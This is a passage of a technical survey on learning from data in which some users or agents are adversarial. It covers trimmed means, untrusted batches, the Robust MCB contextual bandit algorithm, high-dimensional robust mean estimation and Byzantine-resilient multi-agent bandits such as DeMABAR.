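User identifiers don't help when there is only one showing per user. Five showings per user are enough to restore the correct order, but the difference is so small that the platform would need many users to detect it.

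Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, prove a general bound for a variant of the trimmed mean that pulls extreme values in to a cut-off instead of discarding them. Take L values, a fraction α of them false, and let s be the standard deviation of the honest ones. With probability 1 − δ the error is at most of order s√α + s√(log(1/δ)/L). When the values are averages of n rewards, s is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one reward, so the error is of order

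$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{n}} + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{nL}}$$

The second term is ordinary sampling error, which goes to zero as the number of users grows. The first term comes from the adversary's corruption and remains, so with enough users the error is O(σ√(α/n)).

That theorem does not cover the running example, because it sets each cut-off at more than eight times the adversarial fraction from the end, which is impossible when α is 10%. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, prove a bound of the same order for the ordinary trimmed mean. Their bound holds for any adversarial fraction below one half if there are enough users. The learner discards slightly more than a fraction α at each end, so it needs to know α or an upper limit on it.

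### Rare rewards and lighter tails

The bound σ√(α/n) assumes only that rewards have a finite variance, and no better bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose an ad leads to a sale once in 1,000 showings, and each user sees it 100 times. About 10% of honest users will then buy once, and the rest will never buy. If 10% of users report one sale each, the platform cannot tell whether the true sale rate is 0.001 or whether it is zero and the buyers are fake, so it risks an error of 0.001. The bound gives the same figure, since σ and √(α/n) are both about 0.032.

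Extreme honest averages are much rarer when the rewards have light tails, meaning that large deviations are about as unlikely as under a normal distribution. Lugosi and Mendelson show that the adversary's term then improves to order

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 1% adversarial users, α√log(1/α) is 0.021 and √α is 0.1, so the sharper bound is nearly five times smaller, ignoring constants. The logarithm appears because trimming also removes honest users at the other end, and under a normal distribution the top fraction α lies roughly √(2 log(1/α)) standard deviations above the mean. Rewards between 0 and 1 always have light tails in this sense, but in general the bound must then use the width of their range instead of σ. For the rare sales, the range is about thirty times σ, so the sharper bound is useless.

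The median does even better on exactly normal data, where its error is proportional to α with no logarithmic factor, according to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019). But user averages are only approximately normal. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) study machines that each hold n data points and find that the median adds an error of order 1/n when the data are skewed.

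The choice between the median and the trimmed mean can matter a lot for an ad platform, where most people never click. Suppose users click on one ad on 0.5% of page views and on another on 0.2%. After 100 page views per user, 61% of the first ad's users and 82% of the second's have not clicked at all, so both medians are 0 even if everyone is honest. The trimmed means, with 10% removed at each end, are 0.37% and 0.10%, which are too low but in the right order. However, the learner can use the median without knowing α.

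### Untrusted batches

Grouping gives the same benefit in an older problem that doesn't involve bandits. Qiao and Valiant (2017, *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*) consider a company that wants to learn from people's phones which word usually follows a given phrase. Each person types the phrase too rarely for the company to learn much from one phone, and some people may try to sabotage the company's word suggestions.

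In their model, each source supplies a batch of at least n samples from a finite list of outcomes. All but a fraction α of the sources are honest, and each honest source draws its samples from a distribution within distance η of a common target. The remaining sources may send anything, even after seeing all the honest batches. The learner has to estimate the probability of every outcome, and its error is the sum of the absolute errors. Given enough batches, Qiao and Valiant achieve an error of order

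$$\eta + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}$$

When rewards have only two outcomes, as with clicks, the method counts how many users clicked 0 times, once, twice and so on. It then looks for a click rate that would produce nearly the same counts, apart from a share of about 2α of the users. This method uses the full distribution of user averages, while the trimmed mean uses only their order.

*Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) explains the gain over pooling by how much data an adversary has to change. To make a click rate of 0.50 look like 0.51 in pooled data, the adversary has to change 1% of the records. If the records come in batches of 100, the adversary has to change about 8% of the batches, because the two click rates produce visibly different distributions of batch totals. The difference between these distributions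 grows roughly as √n, where n is the batch size, until they barely overlap.

### Why more users do not remove the error

Qiao and Valiant also prove that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many users. For n = 100 and α = 10%, their proof uses click rates of about 49.65% and 50.35%. Honest users produce slightly more click-rich records at the higher rate and slightly more click-poor ones at the lower rate. These two distributions differ by less than 10%, so adversarial users can cancel the difference by sending extra click-rich records when the true rate is the lower one and extra click-poor records when it is the higher one. The combined data then have the same distribution in both cases. More users would let the platform measure that distribution more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which rate is the true one.

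An ad platform therefore gains more accuracy from returning users than from new ones. If the same 2,000 users keep coming back, n rises and the error shrinks towards zero, even though the number of false records grows in proportion to T. If the platform instead attracts new users who each see 100 ads, it collects just as much data, but the trimmed mean can still be off by 0.01 as long as the adversary controls 10% of the users.

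### Many outcomes and uneven users

Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm needs time exponential in the number of outcomes, and its guarantee requires fewer than one adversarial source in 900. Jain and Orlitsky removed both obstacles. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its theorem covers adversarial fractions of up to 40%. When all honest sources share one distribution and there are enough batches, the error is of order

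$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{n}}$$

For a given set of outcomes, such as all words beginning with "b", the algorithm computes how often those outcomes occur in each batch and compares this with the median over all batches. A batch within a few standard deviations of the median gets a score of zero, and any other batch gets the square of its distance from the median. The algorithm then deletes batches at random, with high-scoring batches more likely to be deleted, until the total score is low. Each batch it deletes is adversarial with probability at least 95%. In simulations where up to 49% of batches were adversarial, its estimates were nearly as good as those of a method that knew which batches were adversarial.

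The factor √log(1/α) may be unavoidable for fast algorithms when there are many possible outcomes. Kamath and colleagues reach the same rate with a different approach and prove that, in this setting, a broad class of efficient methods cannot do better in general. Those methods use only estimated averages over the data, so the proof doesn't rule out every fast algorithm. With two outcomes, Qiao and Valiant's method is fast and avoids the logarithmic factor.

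All these rates assume batches of roughly equal size, whereas a real platform has a few heavy users and many occasional ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, allow batches of any size. Their method works as follows:

1. Treat the largest batches, a share 2α of the total, as if each were only as big as the next largest.
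2. Compute a confidence interval for the mean from each batch.
3. Find the largest set of batches whose intervals all have a point in common.
4. Average the means of those batches, weighted by their reduced sizes.

The method tolerates any adversarial fraction below one half, but the reduction in step 1 discards much of what the heaviest users could contribute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that some of this loss is unavoidable, since the error would not fall to zero even if a few honest users supplied unlimited data. The learner can't simply rely on its heaviest users, because a group that small could consist entirely of adversaries.

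## How can a learner find a good policy when some users are adversarial?

A trimmed mean of user averages estimates the click rate of one ad. An ad platform has to choose among many ads, and the best one may depend on what the visitor is looking for. Kwon and colleagues study this larger problem. In their model, a platform has L users and K arms, which are the ads here. (They call the arms actions and write A for their number.) Each page view has three steps:

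1. A user arrives and reveals a *context*, one of S possible situations, such as a search keyword.
2. The platform picks an ad, knowing the context and the user identifier.
3. The user returns a reward.

Honest users draw their contexts from the same distribution and share the same preferences, so ad a in context s has the same mean reward μ(s, a) for all of them. An honest user's reward can be a click or any other quantity with mean between −1 and 1 and variance at most 1. The remaining fraction α of users are adversarial and can report any context and any reward. They know the algorithm, the true means and the history, and they can coordinate. Users can arrive in any order, as long as their activity levels differ by at most a constant factor.

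A *policy* is a rule that names an ad for each context. The platform wants a policy whose average reward from honest users is within ε of the best possible. Kwon and colleagues measure how many interactions per user, n, this requires. They consider only ε smaller than α, because even if the platform ignores identifiers, adversarial users can reduce its clicks per page view by only about α.

A platform could keep adversarial users from affecting anyone else by learning a separate policy for each user, but this takes on the order of SK/ε² interactions per user. If all L users were honest, pooling their data would divide that number by L. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common keywords and five ads, 10% of users are adversarial, and the platform wants an accuracy of 0.05. Ignoring constants, separate learning would take two million page views per user.

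### One ad per user

With a single context, the platform can apply the method of the last section to K ads. It divides its users at random into K groups, shows each group only one ad and picks the ad with the highest trimmed mean of user averages. The error is of order √(α/n), so reaching an error of ε takes about α/ε² interactions per user. For α = 10% and ε = 0.05, that is about 40, regardless of the number of ads.

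If every user saw all K ads in turn, each user's average for an ad would use only n/K showings, and the platform would need K times as many interactions. Splitting the users into groups avoids this. Adversarial users cannot choose their group, so with at least K log K/α users, up to a constant, the adversarial fraction of each group is very probably close to α. The guarantee requires α to be below one third.

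With several contexts, the platform can repeat the procedure in each one and assign every user one ad per context. However, it can't choose the context, so it has to wait for each one to come up. When S contexts are equally common, a user with n page views produces each context about n/S times, so the number of page views needed per user grows to αS/ε². For 1,000 keywords, this is 40,000 page views.

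### One vector per user

Kwon and colleagues use a different method when there are many contexts and few ads. The platform shows ads at random and builds a vector for each user, with one entry for every pair of context and ad. Each entry is the sum of the user's rewards for that pair, multiplied by SK/n. On average, an honest user's vector equals the vector of true mean rewards.

A single vector is very noisy. In the example, it has 5,000 entries, and after 200 page views at most 200 of them are nonzero. Each click adds 25 to the corresponding entry.

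Trimming one entry at a time would fail because only about 4% of honest users have seen any given pair. Discarding the highest 10% of values would therefore remove every honest click and leave an estimate of zero. The platform could instead use only the users who have seen the pair, but adversarial users choose their own contexts. If they all searched for the same keyword every time, they would make up about three quarters of the users with data on each of that keyword's pairs.

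A *high-dimensional robust mean estimator* handles the vectors as wholes. The variance of an honest vector in any direction is at most of order SK/n, and the estimator guarantees a total error, measured as the ordinary distance between two vectors, of order

$$\lVert \hat\mu-\mu\rVert = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\alpha SK}{n}}\right)$$

In the example, the total squared error is about 2.5, again ignoring constants, and the adversary can divide it among the 5,000 entries. Spreading it over the best ad for each of the 1,000 keywords shifts each of those click rates by about 0.05. This does more harm than making two or three click rates completely wrong, because each keyword accounts for only a thousandth of the page views.

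A policy picks one ad per context, so its loss depends on only a few of the entries. Kwon and colleagues show that the loss is at most 2/√S times the total error. This bound is of order √(αK/n) and does not depend on the number of contexts, so about αK/ε² interactions per user are enough. In the example, that is 200 interactions, compared with 40,000 for trimming keyword by keyword.

By choosing the cheaper of the two methods, the platform needs on the order of

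$$\min(S,K)\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon^2}$$

interactions per user when all contexts are equally common. Learning for each user separately takes max(S, K)/α times as many, or 10,000 times in the example. The vector method also needs on the order of SK log(SK)/α users, about 430,000 here.

### How the estimator detects coordinated errors

In high dimensions, even honest users' vectors lie far from their mean. Suppose each user supplies 10,000 numbers, and honest users' numbers are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each number contributes 1 on average to the squared distance, so an honest user's vector is typically about 100 away from the mean.

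Now suppose 10% of users are adversarial and all report the same secret pattern of +1s and −1s. None of these numbers is unusual, and each adversarial vector is exactly 100 from the honest mean, like a typical honest one. Yet together they shift the average by 0.1 in every entry, a total distance of 10. Taking the median of each entry gives a larger error, about 14.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* explains how to detect such a conspiracy. Along the direction of the secret pattern, the adversarial users are 100 away from the honest mean, while honest users have a standard deviation of 1, so the variance in that direction is about 900 instead of 1. In general, a fraction α of users can shift the average by δ in some direction only if they are δ/α away from the honest mean on average, which adds about δ²/α to the variance. If the adversarial users each chose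 their own random pattern, the variance would stay low, but their errors would mostly cancel.

The learner does not have to guess the pattern, because standard linear algebra finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. A method called *filtering* uses this as follows:

1. Compute the average of all the vectors and find the direction of greatest variance.
2. If that variance is no larger than honest data could produce, return the average.
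3. Otherwise, remove vectors that lie far out in that direction, or reduce their weight, and go back to step 1.

Step 3 also removes some honest users, but the rule for choosing vectors ensures that it removes more adversarial users than honest ones. Any adversarial users who remain at the end cannot have moved the average far, because the variance is no longer large in any direction. If honest vectors have variance at most σ² in every direction, the total error is of order σ√α, regardless of how many entries each vector has. In the example this is about 0.3, ignoring constants.

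Kwon and colleagues use a faster method from *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018). It starts with a guess for the mean and looks for user weights that minimize the greatest spread around that guess. No user may get more than 1/((1−α)L) of the total weight, so the algorithm cannot rely on a small group. If the spread becomes small enough, the weighted average is a good estimate. If no choice of weights achieves this, the algorithm uses the result to find the direction in which the guess is wrong, then repeats the process with a better guess. For a fixed α, the running time is nearly proportional to the number of users times the length of the vectors. Earlier methods with the same accuracy were slower by at least a factor of the vector length, which is 5,000 in the keyword example.

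### Robust MCB

On a real platform, a few keywords account for much of the traffic. Users search for these often enough for the platform to average their rewards, but most users never search for a given rare keyword. Kwon and colleagues therefore combine the two methods in an algorithm called Robust MCB, for multitask contextual bandits:

1. Watch which contexts users produce for about α/ε² interactions each, and estimate how common each context is.
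2. Mark the K most common contexts as frequent. For each of them, assign every user one ad at random, and show that ad whenever the user produces the context.
3. In all other contexts, show a random ad.
4. Estimate the mean rewards in frequent contexts by trimmed means over users, and those in rare contexts with the high-dimensional estimator.
5. For each context, choose the ad with the highest estimate.

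Adversarial users could also corrupt Step 1 by constantly searching for a rare keyword to make it look popular. To guard against this, the algorithm turns each user's contexts into a vector of frequencies, rescales the entries so that common and rare contexts vary about equally, and applies the high-dimensional estimator. It never decides which users are adversarial.

Write ν_j for the probability of the j-th most common context. With enough users and α below one third, the loss of the learned policy is, with probability at least two thirds, of order

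$$H\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{n}},\qquad H=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sqrt{\nu_j}+\sqrt{K\sum_{j>K}\nu_j}$$

where the first sum stops at S if there are fewer contexts than ads. The first part of H comes from the frequent contexts and the second from the rare ones. The platform needs about H²α/ε² interactions per user, and H² is of order min(S, K) when all contexts are equally common.

Uneven traffic can reduce H. With 1,000 equally common keywords and 100 ads, H² is about 160. If the frequency of the j-th keyword is proportional to 1/j², H² falls to about 23, so the platform needs only a seventh as many interactions. More generally, Kwon and colleagues consider frequencies proportional to 1/j^(1+γ). For γ between 0 and 1, the factor min(S, K) shrinks to min(S, K)^(1−γ), and from γ = 1 upwards only logarithms of it remain. Uneven traffic helps little when the platform has few ads. With five ads, H² is about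 6 for both equal and 1/j² frequencies.

### Why about α²/ε² interactions are necessary

Kwon and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every algorithm. Suppose there is one context and two ads, and honest users click on the worse ad with probability 1/2 and on the better one with probability 1/2 + ε. The adversarial users want the clicks on the better ad, pooled across all users, to look like tosses of a fair coin.

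If each user sees the better ad once, this is easy. With α = 10% and ε = 0.01, honest users click 51% of the time, so the adversarial users click 41% of the time and bring the total to exactly 50%. With two showings per user, they also have to get the number of users with zero, one and two clicks right:

| Clicks in two showings | Honest users | Adversarial users | All users together |
|---|---|---|---|
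| 0 | 24.01% | 33.91% | 25% |
| 1 | 49.98% | 50.18% | 50% |
| 2 | 26.01% | 15.91% | 25% |

The same recipe works for longer records. Write P_p(x) for the probability that a user who clicks with probability p each time produces the record x, a particular sequence of clicks and non-clicks. Each adversarial user picks the record x with probability

$$E(x)=\frac{P_{1/2}(x)-(1-\alpha)\,P_{1/2+\epsilon}(x)}{\alpha}$$

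The mixture of honest and adversarial records then matches the fair coin exactly. This requires that E(x) is never negative, so no record may be more than 1/(1−α) times as likely from an honest user as from a fair coin. Records made up entirely of clicks are the first to exceed this limit. In the example, the limit is 1.11, and an honest user is 1.02⁶ = 1.13 times as likely as a fair coin to click six times out of six, so the exact match works only for up to five showings per user.

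Beyond that, the adversary can ignore records that are too rare for anyone to produce. In n tosses of a fair coin, heads seldom outnumber tails by more than a few times √n, and even among L users the excess will almost certainly stay below 4√(n log L). A record with t more clicks than non-clicks is at most about e^(2εt) times as likely from an honest user as from a fair coin. This ratio stays below 1/(1−α) for every record that matters as long as ε√(n log L) is less than a small fraction of α. Kwon and colleagues prove that the disguise works up to

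$$n = \frac{0.01\,\alpha^2}{\epsilon^2\log L}$$

Up to this point, the records look practically the same whichever ad is better, so the platform can do no better than guess at random. Every user clicks on the other ad with probability one half, so those clicks don't help identify the adversarial users. The argument resembles Qiao and Valiant's for untrusted batches, but here the learner also decides which ad each user sees.

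The proof shows how the requirement grows, but its constants are too small to be useful in practice. With a million users, α = 10% and ε = 0.001, α²/ε² is 10,000, while the formula guarantees a successful disguise for only seven showings per user.

### Many contexts and many ads

To extend the limit, Kwon and colleagues give each context its own best ad, chosen at random. Each adversarial user prepares one record and uses the next entry in it whenever the platform shows the best ad for the current context. The disguise holds until some user has seen best ads more than m times, where m is the limit from the two-ad case. Until then, the platform can do no better than guess which ad to show.

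When there are many more contexts than ads, a user rarely produces the same context twice and each guess is right with probability 1/K, so a user needs about Km interactions to see best ads m times. When there are many more ads than contexts, the platform could make one correct guess count repeatedly by showing a user the same ad each time a context recurs. But it will have guessed right in only a few of the user's contexts, and each of those comes up once in S interactions, so the user needs about Sm interactions to see best ads m times.

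An algorithm that found a good policy much sooner could follow it for the rest of its interactions and show some user best ads more than m times too early. This almost never happens if all clicks really are fair coin tosses, and the platform cannot tell the two situations apart before it happens. The result is a requirement of about

$$\min(S,K)\cdot\frac{\alpha^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

interactions per user. (In the exact theorem, the exponent of min(S, K) is slightly below 1.) For 1,000 keywords and five ads, with α = 10% and ε = 0.05, this is 20, compared with the 200 that are known to be enough.

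The theorem assumes that the number of users is at most polynomial in S, K and 1/ε. If there are more than K^S users, the platform can give every possible policy its own group. All of a user's interactions then contribute to a single average, the reward of that group's policy, so the frequency of each context no longer matters. The first method applies with whole policies in place of ads, and the factor min(S, K) disappears. This exception has little practical value because the number of policies grows so quickly. Ten keywords and five ads already allow almost ten million policies, each of which needs a group of users, and recruiting them all would reduce the interactions per user only fivefold.

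### The remaining factor of α

The upper bound contains α and the lower bound α², so they differ by a factor of 10 when 10% of users are adversarial and by a factor of 100 when 1% are. Kwon and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about rewards. Their algorithm requires only that rewards have a finite variance, whereas the lower bound assumes that rewards are clicks, for which a user's average is much less likely to be extreme.

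With a single context, existing results on the trimmed mean explain the gap almost completely. If we assume only that rewards have finite variance, the example of rare sales in the last section shows that an adversary can cause an error of order √(α/n), so α/ε² interactions per user are necessary. For clicks, the sharper bound of Lugosi and Mendelson gives an error of order α√(log(1/α)/n), so the platform needs only about α² log(1/α)/ε² interactions per user, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

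Closing the gap is difficult when there are many contexts, because the platform then needs the high-dimensional estimator. Kwon and colleagues suggest that it might require new estimators for *sub-Gaussian* vectors (those with light tails in every direction) whose variances are unknown. Until 2024, the best efficient method for sub-Gaussian vectors in general had an error of order √α. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, reduced this to order α^(1−1/k) for any fixed k. With k = 4, the α in the number of interactions would become α^1.5. However, the number of users needed and the running time grow as a power of the vector's length, and that power increases with k. The paper cites evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid this growth.

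It is also unclear whether the new estimators suit click data. In the keyword example, one click changes an entry by 25, which is at least five standard deviations. If honest users click 60% of the time, about 2% of them would have a value that large in a given entry, compared with fewer than one in a million under a normal distribution. The vectors are therefore far from sub-Gaussian on this scale, even though each click is only 0 or 1. For many contexts, the correct power of α still appears to be open.

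### Experiments

Kwon and colleagues tested Robust MCB on synthetic data in which the best arm led by about 0.3 in every context. In the main experiments, 20% of the users were adversarial. They started with ten contexts, ten arms and 30 interactions per user, then varied each number separately, averaging over 50 runs. They compared Robust MCB with two versions of UCB, one that learned separately for each user and one that pooled all data and ignored the identifiers.

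Robust MCB found better policies than either. The separate learners had little chance of finding a good policy because 30 interactions are too few to try all 100 pairs of context and arm. Increasing only the number of contexts or only the number of arms did not make Robust MCB's policy worse, as expected from the factor min(S, K). The theory gives little indication of how good the policy should be in this setting. With its constant set to 1, the bound for equally common contexts is a loss of 0.26, only slightly below the loss of about 0.27 from choosing arms at random.

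Another experiment compared Robust MCB with the corruption-robust algorithm of Liu, Li and Li, using two contexts, five arms, 500 users and 500 interactions per user. As α rose, a small fraction of adversarial users misled Liu et al.'s algorithm, while Robust MCB withstood the attack. If 5% of these users are adversarial, they control 12,500 of the 250,000 rewards. Liu et al.'s algorithm was designed for a limited corruption budget and does not use the identifiers. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of identifiers and is weaker evidence of which algorithm is better designed.

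Robust MCB takes as input the fraction of users expected to be adversarial. Kwon and colleagues set this to 10% and varied the true fraction from 0 to 30%. The algorithm still outperformed the others when the true fraction was below 10%, but it began to lose its robustness above that. They conclude that guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. This agrees with the theory of the trimmed mean, in which an upper limit on α can replace the true value, though the error bound grows correspondingly.

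In a test with 20 contexts, ten arms and 50 interactions per user, adding users improved the policy only until there were about SK/α of them. After that, only more interactions with each user helped. Robust MCB also tolerated small random differences between honest users' preferences. Because all the data were simulated, the experiments cannot show how similar real users' preferences are or how real attackers would behave.

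### Losses during learning

The guarantee for Robust MCB applies to its final policy. While it learns, it assigns ads at random, so a platform with ads A and B would lose about 0.05 clicks per page view. Kwon and colleagues only sketch how to keep regret low during learning too. If there are at least as many ads as contexts, the platform can work in phases that double in length. After each phase, it computes new trimmed means and drops the ads that are clearly worse.

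This does not work when there are more contexts than ads, because the high-dimensional estimator limits only the total error. Its estimates for a few keywords may be completely wrong, and the platform cannot tell which, so it can't safely eliminate an ad for any particular keyword. Kwon and colleagues propose exploring with only a fraction 1/√S of users and using the best policy found so far to choose ads for everyone else. With 1,000 keywords, about 3% of users would see random ads. This requires on the order of S^(3/2)K users, and the regret is low only on average, since users in the exploring group keep getting poor recommendations. They leave open whether an algorithm can have low regret for every user.

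Later work has obtained full regret bounds in related models. Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*, study M agents that choose arms themselves and report to a central server, with a fraction α of them adversarial. Rewards depend linearly on d unknown weights. This allows the server to estimate each arm's reward separately and eliminate arms safely. Over T rounds, the regret of each honest agent is of order

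$$\left(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\right)\sqrt{dT}$$

apart from logarithms, and they prove that a term of order α√T is unavoidable. With many agents, the average loss falls below ε after about α²d/ε² rounds. The requirement contains α² instead of α because they assume normally distributed noise.

Kwon and colleagues also suggested future work on *Markov decision processes*, where each action affects the situation the learner faces next, as when an ad changes what a visitor searches for afterwards. Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed an algorithm for these problems, and its regret is near-optimal when slightly less than a third of the agents are adversarial. All honest agents follow the same policy at any given time, so they collect similar amounts of data about each situation and the server has to discard little of it.

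*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) adds robust averaging to Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. In its simulations, corrupted agents reported a value of minus one million for every action. When the server took plain averages, corrupting 0.1% of the agents made the estimates unusable. With robust averaging, learning remained stable, and honest agents still benefited from sharing their data.

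## What changes when several learners share data and some of them lie?

In the model of Kwon and colleagues, one platform chooses every ad, and users only supply rewards. A large platform may instead run many servers, each of which chooses ads for its own visitors, sees their clicks and exchanges reports with the other servers. Each server is then a separate learner, called an *agent*. An attacker who takes over a server can put any numbers in its reports to the others.

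An honest agent is safer than a platform that relies on its users, because it can always ignore others' reports and use only its own data. A server that does this, running UCB1 to choose between ads A and B, loses about 1,100 clicks over a million page views. Ten honest servers that pool their data need to show B roughly as many times in total as one server would alone, so each loses only about 110 clicks. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if a server loses fewer clicks to other servers' lies than the roughly 990 it saves.

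### Honest agents with corrupted rewards

Liu and colleagues study a milder problem, in which all V agents are honest but a weak adversary corrupts the rewards they observe. The budget C now covers the corruption of all agents together. Their algorithm divides the arms among the agents, one of which acts as leader:

1. Each agent explores about K/V of the arms. The leader adds the arm that currently looks best to every agent's share.
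2. During an epoch, each agent draws its arms at random. Arms that looked bad earlier get a low probability, and the others share the rest equally.
3. At the end of the epoch, the agents send their average rewards to the leader. For each arm, the leader averages the reports of the agents that explored it.
4. The leader marks an arm as bad if it has fallen too far behind, and restores a bad arm if its average has recovered. The next epoch is four times as long.

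The total regret of all agents is of order

$$V\,C+\frac{K\log^2 T}{\Delta}$$

where Δ is the smallest gap. Without corruption, the total hardly grows with the number of agents, so each agent's share falls roughly as 1/V. The corruption term, however, contains a factor V.

This factor arises because most arms have only one agent exploring them. Suppose ten servers divide 20 ads, and only one server explores ad B. In an epoch of 10,000 page views per server, bots can raise B's apparent click rate there from 0.5 to just over 0.6 with about 1,000 false clicks. The leader's average for B comes from that server alone, so no other server's data dilutes the false clicks. If B now looks better than A, the leader adds it to every server's share. In the next epoch, ten servers may each show B on most of 40,000 page views. Together they lose up to 40,000 clicks, which is about 40, or 4V, for each false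 click.

*Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes the factor V by letting every agent explore all the arms available to it. When all ten servers explore B, 1,000 false clicks at one of them raise the overall average by only 0.01. The corruption term in the total regret falls from VC to C, or C/V per agent. The algorithm also needs no leader, because each agent calculates its own estimates from everyone's reports.

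Agents may have access to different arms, as when a product is on sale only in some countries. If at least V_min agents share each arm, the corruption term in the total regret is (V/V_min)C. Ghaffari and colleagues achieve this by dividing each agent's total reward from an arm by its expected number of draws, then weighting these averages equally. If they pooled all draws instead, an agent that drew an arm often would dominate the estimate, and corrupting that one agent would do far more harm. Their bound for pooling, the simpler method, again contains VC.

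Sharing the work in this way does not help when every server's data is corrupted. If bots make up a steady 1% of each server's visitors, C/V is 10,000 clicks per server over a million page views. A plain average also gives little protection against a server that always sends false reports. If one of ten servers always reports a click rate of 0 for A, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.54. If two do, it falls to 0.48, which is below B's rate. Ghaffari and colleagues leave false messages between agents to future work.

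### A minority of lying agents

Computer scientists call an agent that may choose any arm and send any message a *Byzantine agent*. Such agents have no corruption budget, so the learner needs a limit on their number instead. In the linear bandit problem of Mitra and colleagues, with M agents and d unknown weights, this limit is a fraction α below one half. The central server, which is trusted, works in phases:

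1. The server chooses a mix of the remaining arms that tells it as much as possible about all their rewards, and divides the draws equally among the agents.
2. Each agent estimates the d weights from its own rewards and sends them to the server.
3. For each remaining arm, the server calculates the reward that each agent's weights predict and takes the median of the M predictions.
4. The server drops any arm whose median is too far below the highest one. It then halves the target precision e and starts the next phase.

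The server takes medians of predicted rewards because the more obvious method, robustly averaging the weight vectors, can increase the regret by a factor of √d.

A short calculation explains the regret bound. To reach precision e, M honest agents would need about d/e² draws in total, or d/(Me²) each. After T rounds, e has therefore shrunk to about √(d/(MT)). Adversarial agents can shift a median by more than this, so the server uses a margin proportional to (1 + α√M)e. The arms that remain are worse than the best one by at most about this margin, so over T rounds each honest agent loses about

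$$T\,(1+\alpha\sqrt{M})\sqrt{\frac{d}{MT}}=\left(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\right)\sqrt{dT}$$

apart from logarithms. An agent working alone would lose about √(dT). With 10% adversarial agents, 100 agents reduce this loss to about 20% and 10,000 agents to about 11%, but no number of agents can reduce it below 10%.

The α term remains because the adversary can make two different cases look identical, which is also why more users cannot remove the error in Qiao and Valiant's problem. Suppose the learner knows the mean of arm A, while arm B is either slightly better or slightly worse, and rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. An honest agent sees at most T rewards from B, so the adversary can hide which case is true as long as the gap between the arms' means is at most of order α/√T. With α = 10% and a million rounds, the gap can be up to about 0.00014. At that gap, each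 honest agent loses at least 70 on average in at least one of the two cases, compared with an α√T of 100.

Mitra and colleagues prove a lower bound of order α√T that holds for any number of agents if the server gives every agent the same arm in each round, as it does in their algorithms. The proof uses only two arms, so it does not show whether the α term must also grow with √d.

### Agents without a central server

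Without a trusted server, each agent has to filter the reports it receives from its neighbours. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) adapts UCB1 to this setting. In every round, each agent tells its neighbours how often it has drawn each arm and the arm's average reward. For each arm, the recipient ignores neighbours that have drawn it much less often than the recipient has. It then discards the f highest and f lowest of the remaining averages, where f is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours it may have, and averages the rest with its own. This combined average is more reliable than the agent's own, so UCB needs a smaller exploration bonus. If too few reports are left to trim, the agent uses its own average and the usual bonus.

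Agents send only averages of their own rewards, because passing on the filtered averages would add each round's error to that of the round before. With this precaution, an honest agent's regret bound is never worse than UCB1's, and the honest agents as a group have a better one if every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours.

The improvement is limited because, even with thousands of honest neighbours, the reduced bonus leaves the main term of the bound at least a quarter as large as UCB1's. In simulations, the agents did better than UCB1 alone when the network was fixed, but sometimes did worse when it changed at random. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the worse results as a possible gap between theory and practice.

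### DeMABAR

Hu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, aim for a regret that falls in proportion to the number of neighbours. Their algorithm, DeMABAR, is built on BARBAR but fixes the same epoch lengths for all agents in advance, as BARBAT does for a single learner. It takes a parameter α, the largest fraction of bad neighbours it should tolerate, which must be below one half. Each epoch has five steps:

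1. Every agent plans how often to draw each arm, in inverse proportion to the square of the arm's estimated gap. Agents with more neighbours plan fewer draws, because they share the work. The arm that looks best gets all the remaining rounds.
2. The agent draws arms at random in these proportions.
3. It sends its neighbours the total reward from each arm and the planned number of draws.
4. It filters the reports it has received and calculates an average for each arm.
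5. It uses these averages to update the estimated gaps.

The filter in step 4 treats each arm separately. It first removes reports based on too few planned draws. Honest agents' estimates of the same gap may differ by a factor of up to four, so each agent plans up to 16 times as many draws as it needs itself. If this leaves less than a share 1 − 2α of the neighbours, the filter restores all the reports, which lowers the precision. It then sorts the average rewards, discards equal numbers from the top and bottom until a share 1 − 2α is left, and averages the rest to give a trimmed mean. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues do not guarantee that an agent's own average survives the trimming.

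When only rewards are corrupted, agents can relay messages over several steps of the network. Byzantine agents could alter the messages they relay, so when they are present, each agent uses only messages from its immediate neighbours.

### When the corruption budget matters

Suppose seven honest servers report click rates for A of 0.57, 0.58 and so on up to 0.63, while three others report 0. With α = 0.3, the filter discards the three lowest and three highest reports. The remaining four have an average of 0.585, so A still looks better than B. If the attacker also changes the report of 0.60 to 0, one false report remains with 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59, and the average drops to 0.435, which is below B's rate.

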